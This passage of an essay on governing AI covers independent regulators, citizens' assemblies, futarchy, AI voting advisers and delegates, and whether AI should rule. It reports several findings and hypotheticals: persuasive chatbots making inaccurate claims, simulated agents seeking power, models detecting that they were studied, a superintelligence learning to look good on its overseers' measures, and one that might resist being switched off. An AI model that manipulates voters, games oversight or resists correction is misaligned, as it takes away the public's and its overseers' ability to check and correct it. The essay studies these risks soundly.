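The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to let Trump immediately remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, citing a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the 1780s. The votes in the two cases were 6–3 and 5–4, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). Congress probably can't use this exception for AI by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because the ruling, according to a footnote, doesn't cover new powers with little connection to monetary policy. Five-year terms wouldn't protect officials from removal either, because a fixed term alone only limits how long they can stay, according to another footnote.

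The majority in *Slaughter* argued on democratic grounds that officials answer to the president, who answers to voters. This is a reasonable application of error correction, since voters can't remove a commissioner. But a president who can fire AI regulators can also tell them to approve a friendly company's model, and voters may never find out.

Anthropic's framework has some protections that don't depend on job security. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation, and might have to ask a court to impose any penalty. These limits would make it harder to punish a company the president dislikes. They would do much less to stop the agency from ignoring a dangerous model, because the framework explains how a company can challenge a penalty but not how anyone else can challenge a failure to act.

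*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes giving independence instead to a private AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Only the regulator's board could remove its members, and members from outside the industry would outnumber those from AI companies. A levy on computing providers would fund salaries of around $1 million for engineers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have backed versions of the idea.

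An industry-funded regulator has a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debts they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas's levy makes the regulator's budget less dependent on any one AI company. But the president would regain some control, because the supervising agency would approve the rules and could veto new board members.

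### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly takes power from politicians without giving it to experts. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then select members from those who accept so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

A small assembly directly addresses rational ignorance, because a single vote matters much more in a small group. In an assembly of 99 people, a member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Members also get time to study and usually some pay for doing it.

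Landemore, who helped to oversee a French assembly on assisted dying, wants assemblies chosen by lot to do much of the work of parliaments, rather than just give occasional advice. She argues that they include the kinds of people who rarely run for office, and that their members don't need to raise money or win re-election.

Ireland has the most famous results. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair backed same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. Irish politicians had long avoided changing the country's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

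The assembly's vote was close to the public's, but that doesn't show it changed many minds. About three quarters of voters told an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may have helped mainly by showing nervous politicians that change was safe. A later assembly recommended replacing the constitution's language about women in the home, but in March 2024 voters rejected the government's two amendments by 68% and 74%. The government had altered the assembly's proposals, so it's unclear whether voters rejected the assembly's ideas or the new wording.

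In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". The convention produced 149 in June 2020. He rejected three straight away, and his government weakened or dropped many others. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

Several assemblies have discussed AI. In 2019, two British citizens' juries with 36 members in total considered whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy to explanations for medical diagnosis, but thought explanations mattered at least as much for hiring and criminal justice. This sensible distinction suggests that ordinary people can reason about AI if given time. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 residents to advise on the EU's AI policy. Both exercises were advisory, and neither asked people to make the hardest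 decision, whether to stop a model that might be catastrophic.

Critics of citizens' assemblies point out that nobody can vote their members out, and that most of the population has no part in the discussion. Organisers also choose the question and the experts, which gives them a lot of influence over the answer. Most people decline the invitation, so members may be unusually public-spirited or have more free time, even if their ages and incomes match those of the wider population. Ireland answered the objection about accountability by leaving the final decision to a referendum. That works well for constitutional changes but would be far too slow for every rule about AI.

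### Voting on goals and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy around 2000, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters or their representatives would choose how to measure success, and betting markets would choose the policies. Suppose a city decides that its goal is a high score for housing affordability in five years' time, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone proposes allowing six-storey buildings near stations, and the city opens two markets:

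- In one, a contract pays $1 per point of the final score if the city adopts the proposal. It trades at $62.
- In the other, a contract pays $1 per point if the city rejects the proposal. It trades at $55.

Traders apparently expect the proposal to raise the score by seven points, so the city adopts it. Everyone who traded in the "rejected" market gets their money back. Anyone who thinks the score will reach 70 with the new buildings can buy the first contract and expect to make $8, and their buying pushes its price up. The chance to make or lose money gives people a reason to study the question or stay out of the market. If Caplan is right that voters indulge pleasant beliefs because they lose nothing by being wrong, futarchy should discourage this, because traders who are wrong lose money.

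But the prices can differ even if the proposal has no effect. Suppose the economy is equally likely to boom or slump, and the score will be 60 in a boom and 40 in a slump whatever the city does. The council is more confident in good times, so it would adopt the proposal in 80% of booms but only 20% of slumps. The "adopted" contract is then worth 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $40 = $56, and the "rejected" contract is worth $44. The $12 gap comes entirely from the council's tendency to adopt proposals in booms.

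Hanson answers that the bias comes from decision-makers who act on something traders don't know. If the final prices determined the decision automatically, and traders already knew whatever the council knew, most of the bias would disappear. But a real council would probably want to keep some discretion, which would bring the bias back.

Another solution is to decide a few proposals by coin toss and pay out only on those, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the economy. If the city did this for one proposal in a hundred, the "adopted" contract would pay out once in 200 times, and the trader's expected profit would shrink from $8 to 4 cents. Traders would need much bigger stakes to make research worthwhile, and the city would sometimes have to adopt a policy that everyone thought was bad.

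Rich people might also try to buy a result by pushing a price up. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson and colleagues, manipulators did not make prices less accurate, because other traders profited by betting against them. This depends on the other traders having enough money. A company that expected to earn billions from a new model might be willing to lose $50 million to get it approved.

Governments have barely tried any of this. Hanson worked on a Pentagon research project that would have let people bet on political events in the Middle East, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2003 after senators accused it of inviting bets on terrorism. Cryptocurrency groups have been more willing to experiment. MetaDAO has used conditional markets on the price of its own token to make decisions since late 2023. In 2025 Optimism, another blockchain project, asked forecasters using play money to pick which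 projects should get grants, and they greatly overestimated how much the winners would grow. These trials show that the mechanism can run, but they can't show much about how it would handle a national budget, because a token's owners all want its price to rise, while citizens disagree about what counts as success.

### Building homes and stopping dangerous models

Auckland has already tried something like Jones's remedy in housing policy. An appointed panel could make a bold plan without fearing the next election, but voters could still punish the councillors who approved it. The city's councils had also merged by then, so the panel probably deserves only part of the credit.

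Enlightened preference voting would do much less for housing if towns kept control, because it estimates what existing residents would want if they knew more and leaves out people who would like to move in. Homeowners who learned that extra supply lowers prices might even oppose new flats more strongly. Futarchy has a similar weakness. If the homeowners in a suburb chose property values as their goal, the market would favour the policies that best kept newcomers out. Both methods would work better across a whole region. So would a citizens' assembly, which could then include tenants who had never thought of attending a planning meeting.

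For AI, a regulator that already has legal powers would be by far the fastest option. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and the FAA grounded about 171 similar Boeing jets the next day. Anthropic's framework would similarly let the agency restrict a model immediately if a catastrophe seemed imminent, with the restriction lifted if a court didn't uphold it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a supermajority of commissioners to agree before an agency acts, which would reduce a president's control. But that would slow the agency and let a minority of commissioners stop it from blocking a model, so an emergency power would need to be exempt from the supermajority rule.

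Betting markets can react within minutes, but they are least reliable for the worst disasters. A contract that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless because its owner would not survive to collect, so its price doesn't measure the danger. Markets might still give useful warnings about smaller accidents.

Citizens' assemblies are too slow for emergencies. In Ireland, 18 months passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum. Assemblies could be more useful beforehand, by advising the legislature on the clear objective that Tucker thinks an agency needs. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new model will help someone kill a million people. But deciding how small that chance must be before a company may release the model is a value judgment, and 99 citizens with a few weekends to think about it are at least as well placed to make it as the engineers.

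## Using AI to help citizens decide, or to decide for them

A citizens' assembly gives its members experts to question and time to think, but everyone else has to vote without either. AI could give every voter some of the same help. It could also draft compromises between people who disagree, vote on citizens' behalf, or run the government for them.

### An adviser for every voter

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants to build what he calls political superintelligence, meaning AI tools that help citizens and officials see what is going on, understand the trade-offs and act effectively. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he compares AI to the printing press, which made information easier to get. He expects AI to change politics even more because it can also find the relevant information, analyse it and explain it. In Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races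 to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, he says he hopes people will use AI to oversee AI better instead of losing power to it.

Quick advice from AI would help some voters more than others. If AI cut an hour of study to a minute, the cost of a voter's time would fall from $20 to 33 cents. On the odds that Gelman and his colleagues estimated, 33 cents is still about 200 times what the average vote is worth to a selfish American voter, so AI wouldn't end rational ignorance. But for a voter who cares about the whole country, that minute of study could be worth $25 or more. Hall's plan therefore depends on voters being public-spirited, which most of them seem to be.

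The advice also has to be good. Hall's lab found that AI models favour some political views over others on contested issues, although Americans say they want less slanted answers. In Japan, models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read a lot on the party's website but little from established newspapers or other parties. A rival party could exploit this by publishing more text for machines to read. Hall thinks better tests, and deals that give AI models access to good journalism, would fix much of this.

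Poor sourcing seems fixable, but slant is harder to fix because an adviser that corrects voters' mistakes will sometimes seem biased to them. Someone who asks whether building more homes pushes up rents should probably hear that Auckland's experience suggests the opposite, even if the answer annoys them.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

An AI adviser that can correct mistaken beliefs can also create them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and how much information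 they had about each participant.

Giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it little more persuasive. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The best instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. When Hackenburg's team combined the most persuasive methods, the AI moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

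The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. One possible reason is that a model instructed to keep producing evidence runs out of true evidence.

Views about candidates are harder to change. In a paper in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points out of 100 in the United States and by about 10 in the other two countries. A real campaign would probably achieve less, because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics and most voters would ignore one that a campaign sent them. But many people already ask chatbots about politics, and a company could try to influence an election by slightly tilting the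 answers, without running a campaign.

### Machines that draft the compromise

AI can also help people who disagree to find something they can all accept. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of the "Habermas Machine", which they named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about fair public discussion. It worked like this:

1. About five people each wrote down their opinion on a political question.
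2. The AI drafted several statements for the whole group and predicted how each person would rank them.
3. It used these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts, and showed people the best ones.
4. People criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, the researchers picked the human mediators at random from the participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI outperforms professional mediators. The AI also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

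Others have since tried AI with much larger groups. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's. The thousands of ideas would have taken officials weeks to read. A Google AI tool sorted them into themes and picked out points of agreement.

AI might also help people who don't know how to talk to officials. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which Sharoff suggests that AI could turn people's everyday experiences into clear arguments for public debate. That could help a tenant speaking at a planning meeting for the first time, though it could help the regular objectors just as much.

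AI could also go further and replace people in the discussion altogether. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, each person has an AI representative. The representatives propose statements of common ground and rank them, and the highest-ranked statement wins. This always produces a winner, but the researchers compare it to a popularity contest that rewards bland statements. For example, "Build more affordable homes in suitable places" would do well in most towns, but the council couldn't use it to decide whether to approve a particular block of flats.

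### An agent that votes for its owner

An AI delegate would follow politics for one citizen and advise or act for that person. Hall imagines delegates that watch school board meetings, comment on proposed regulations, claim benefits their owners didn't know about and suggest how to vote. In Poets&Quants for Execs' *Training AI To Govern For Us*, he and two colleagues describe how a class of 30 Stanford students built simple ones:

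1. Each student voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the votes would later serve as a test.
2. The student then talked to an AI model about how they made such decisions, and a program saved the answers in a file.
3. The model read that file whenever it had to vote. Nobody retrained it, so it knew only what the file told it about the student.
4. The delegate voted on the original ten proposals, and the researchers counted the matches.

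The AI delegates matched their students 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Two delegates got all ten right. One of their students had asked her delegate for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him.

The class used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's best models would probably do better. It would also help to know how often the students would have agreed with themselves a week later. Hall admits that on many issues he and the class weren't sure what they thought, and that the AI sometimes seemed to be doing their thinking for them.

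In a large electorate, a bias shared by AI delegates would do more harm than random mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 citizens oppose a plan, 400 support it, and delegates vote as their citizens would 62% of the time. If the delegates are equally accurate for both sides, they reject the plan by 524 votes to 476. If they match 80% of supporters but only 50% of opponents, their overall accuracy is still 62%, but they pass the plan by 620 votes to 380.

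A delegate that starts out faithful may not stay that way. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports an experiment with 3,680 sessions, in which models from three companies summarised a technical document. A simulated manager quickly accepted half of the summaries and repeatedly rejected the others, saying only that they still didn't fully meet the instructions. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether poor performers might be "shut down and replaced", then asked the models about politics.

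Repetitive work made the models more likely to question the legitimacy of the system and to agree that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and manners made no big difference. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for their future selves. Models that read notes from the repetitive jobs gave more radical answers even after easy work.

The shifts were only about 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale, so "Marxist" somewhat overstates them. Some models also showed signs of detecting that they were in a study. The researchers think the models were imitating how people write about such jobs, and a changed survey answer doesn't prove that a delegate would vote differently. But a delegate might spend years filling in forms for its owner, and few owners would ever read its notes.

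Other people can also manipulate AI delegates. In another of Hall's experiments, AI matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed the AI's advice. If millions of delegates ran on the same model, a lobbyist could try thousands of wordings on a private copy and submit the one that worked best.

Finally, the company that makes the model controls the delegate. Hall asks what would happen if someone told their delegate to file a complaint against that company. He wants companies to owe users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would reveal any breach. Without these protections, delegates could give a few companies more influence over elections than any newspaper owner has had.

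### Parliaments of agents

Even faithful AI delegates would have to make decisions together. Hall gave a group of AI agents conflicting goals and too little money to meet them all, and encouraged them to write a constitution. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their time debating procedure, and expressed concern that they had created loopholes they could no longer track.

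The Stanford class then put its delegates into a simulated legislature, where they could buy and sell votes with tokens. One delegate sensibly sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the others. But another voted against every one of its student's preferences without explaining why, and many delegates bribed others that already agreed with them. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the delegates had little reason to spend them carefully. They also had information about how their students would vote, but not about how much the students cared about each issue, which a legislator needs to make a good deal.

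AI delegates have done better with simpler jobs. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents* describes four weeks in which 239 agents allocated a community fund for their owners. The agents paid for a range of things, including 3D-printing supplies, a study of trauma and a deliberately strange bucket hat. They also worked on their own constitution in a forum with 469 public posts.

Better rules may help. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small country of 17 AI agents, given traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, and put it through a budget crisis and a water shortage. They scored how much the agents tried to entrench their own power, such as by proposing to silence the opposition.

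| Rules | Power-seeking score | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak constitution, open debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter of principles, open debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter of principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The charter halved the score, and adding a mediator halved it again. But the score came from a program that searched for incriminating language, and the charter instructed agents to protect minorities and put the public first, so the agents may only have sounded less power-hungry. Srinivasan and Patapati also ran each version only a few times. The results are a good reason to test rules for AI agents before relying on them, but they don't show that a real parliament of agents would behave well.

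### Voters that anyone can copy

AI delegates act for people who already have a vote. If some AI systems came to have interests of their own, they might have a claim to votes too. Someone could then create new voters almost instantly by copying an AI, and could choose their opinions, whereas raising a child takes about eighteen years and parents have little control over how the child will vote.

Suppose each AI had one vote and a copy that qualified cost $10 to make. A billionaire could create 100 million loyal voters for $1 billion, more than enough to decide any American presidential election. Goldstein and Salib point out that elections would then go to whoever could buy the most computing power, and politicians would have little reason to provide anything for ordinary people.

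They suggest several remedies, and think many of them would have to be part of the constitution so that a temporary majority couldn't remove them:

- **Deny votes to AI systems that just do what their owners want.** Their votes would duplicate their owners'. But owners would then have a reason to train their systems to seem independent.
- **Cap the share of the vote that all AI systems have together.** This would stop them from outvoting everyone else. But if they had 20% of the vote and all voted the same way, their candidate would need only 37.5% of the human vote to win.
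- **Limit copying.** This would require officials to count AI systems, and it isn't obvious whether a thousand copies of one program are a thousand voters or one.
- **Make copies differ.** The law could require random variation in each copy's political views, or require every copy to have basic liberal values. Random variation would make it much harder to manufacture a loyal bloc, though somebody would have to check that it really was random.

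A cap and random variation would work better together than either alone. Goldstein and Salib say the right choice depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. If they do, a strict cap would make them another excluded party. Otherwise, the simplest answer is to give them no votes.

### The case for letting AI rule

Governments already use AI for some of their work. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a Brazilian law written entirely by AI and judges who consult chatbots about the meaning of words. A fifth of American state legislative staff reported using AI in 2024. Schneier and Sanders say that AI already helps govern people but won't fully take over governing soon.

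The case for letting AI decide for citizens rests on results. A sufficiently advanced AI could forecast a policy's effects better than any ministry. It would have no seat to defend, no donors to please and no house that loses value when flats are built next door. It could read 10,000 responses to a consultation with equal attention to each. Its designers could also have it count the interests of would-be residents and future children. It could respond to a dangerous new AI model within minutes. In theory, this would deal with ignorant voters, unresponsive politicians and slow procedures.

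Advanced AI also weakens one of Dahl's objections to rule by guardians, that no group of people knows enough to rule. Rost (2026) concedes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might know enough. Rost rejects rule by AI on other grounds, but considers the strongest argument for it to be that it could produce better results.

The claim about self-interest is the weakest part of the argument, because an AI with no interests of its own can still serve somebody else's. Schneier and Sanders describe an American Medicare programme that pays companies for using AI to reject "wasteful" treatment requests, so a company gains when its AI refuses someone an operation. Training might also give an AI goals that nobody intended. Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle how much a homeowner's quiet street should count against a tenant's lower rent. Estlund would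 add that they wouldn't give the forecaster any right to decide.

### The quarrel of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it said was common inside Anthropic, that people will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described this view as a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei. Anthropic disputed this, saying that Amodei has always supported human oversight and that it trains Claude to preserve human control.

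Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had objected earlier in the month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes him as saying that having to give up all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

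Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reprints. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security even if it were true. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more automation is often good. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

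The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many Anthropic employees hold the view. Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told Axios that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that people who expect a handover don't always think it's good.

The Straits Times also cites two of Amodei's earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give humans orders. In February 2026 he said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first is a prediction and the second may refer only to tasks, so neither contradicts his post. But they show that the line between tasks and government can be unclear. Deciding which patients get a scarce treatment, for example, is both a life-critical task and a political decision.

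Amodei's comparison with autocracy is good but not exact. Dictators often neglect people because they gain by it, and an AI might not gain by it. If nobody controlled the AI, its rule could even make citizens more equal to one another, since none of them would have more say than the rest. On the other hand, an AI could stay in power indefinitely, while dictators eventually die. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco's death in 1975.

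### Judging a ruler nobody can understand

Rost argues against rule by AI in more detail. Theories of good government assume that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Philosophers rarely state the assumption because it has always been true. If it stopped being true, citizens couldn't judge what their rulers were doing, so they couldn't hold them to account.

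The test case is deliberately modest. A superintelligent AI has one limited job, such as checking whether countries are obeying a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. The arrangement then faces six tests:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
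| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people stop it from interfering with them arbitrarily? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
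| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost counts four of these failures as structural, meaning that they would persist however people built the system: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience.

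The safeguards on a superintelligence would also tend to fail together, because they would all depend on overseers being able to judge its work. With a central bank, each safeguard covers for weaknesses in the others. Even if the bank is secretive, it can still have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can still replace its head.

Much depends on why people can't understand the AI. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes. Its developer keeps its reasoning hidden as a trade secret, but anyone who saw it could follow it. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Rost expects this, because the AI's advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

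Voters could insist that an AI give reasons people can check. The AI would lose some of its advantage, but perhaps not most of it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could never have discovered a proof may still be able to follow it. This is harder to apply to political decisions, which can rarely be proved correct.

People could judge the AI by its results instead, as patients judge doctors. This would work for frequent decisions whose effects soon become clear. If an AI decided 1,000 planning appeals a year and 100 of its decisions turned out badly instead of 50, people would probably notice. If it decided once a decade whether to go to war, they could learn almost nothing from its record. Rost adds that a superintelligence might understand better than its overseers what their measures leave out, and could learn to look good on those measures. This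 is a problem even for people who care only about results, because they still need to find out what the results are.

Rost considers the objection that the tests guarantee the conclusion, since they come from theories that require citizens to understand their rulers. The first reply is that existing institutions get mixed results, so the tests aren't rigged. But tests can be fair to central banks and still be impossible to pass for anything that people can't understand. The second reply, that the failures reveal an assumption political theory will have to defend or replace, is better. The paper therefore shows that supporters of rule by AI need a new account of what makes a government legitimate and a way to check the AI's results without relying on the AI. It doesn't prove that rule by AI must be wrong.

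### Giving consent and taking it back

Voters might still choose to hand power to an AI. They approve plenty of things they don't fully understand, including treaties, and a referendum would give an AI a better claim to rule than most monarchs have had. But an AI as persuasive as the ones in Hackenburg's experiments could help win the vote on its own appointment. The vote would count as consent only if it followed a long campaign in which people could get advice from sources the AI didn't control.

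If citizens voted to let AI decide for them, later generations would live under an arrangement they never agreed to. Mill argued that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A vote to give up voting forever has the same problem. A handover that later voters could reverse would avoid it, so whether citizens can consent to one depends largely on whether people could take their power back.

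A law saying that they could would not be enough. Rost describes three ways to make sure that a superintelligence would accept being switched off:

- It could genuinely value accepting correction, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.
- Its design could make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable.
- It could be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligence that people wanted to put in charge.

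Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI will decide for itself that keeping people's trust requires accepting their control. That would be welcome, but it would leave the decision with the AI.

Ancient Rome had a similar problem. In 458 BC it made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days of a possible six months. Rost points out that he had unusual powers but ordinary abilities, and other Romans could have punished him if he had stayed in office. The limits eventually failed. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and his opponents assassinated him to end his rule.

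People might also lose influence to AI gradually and without meaning to, never making one big decision that they could reverse. A legislature might give the AI another job each year because it had done the last one well, and several more during a crisis. Every step could be lawful and popular, yet nobody would have voted on the handover as a whole.

By then they might not know how to govern without AI. If a ministry stops hiring and 5% of its staff leave each year, only about 36% remain after twenty years. Voters could still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but if they did, there might be nobody who could run the power grid or pay pensions. To keep this right usable, a government could make each department work without AI for a few weeks every year. That would be expensive, and the government would face constant pressure to skip it.

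Goldstein and Salib prefer a version that doesn't hand power to the AI. A superintelligence could spend the equivalent of millions of years thinking about how society should live, then propose policies and defend them in public, with no more power to impose them than anyone else. They doubt this would change much, because the AI might struggle to convince people of its unfamiliar ideals. The persuasion experiments raise the opposite worry, that it might convince people even when it was wrong.
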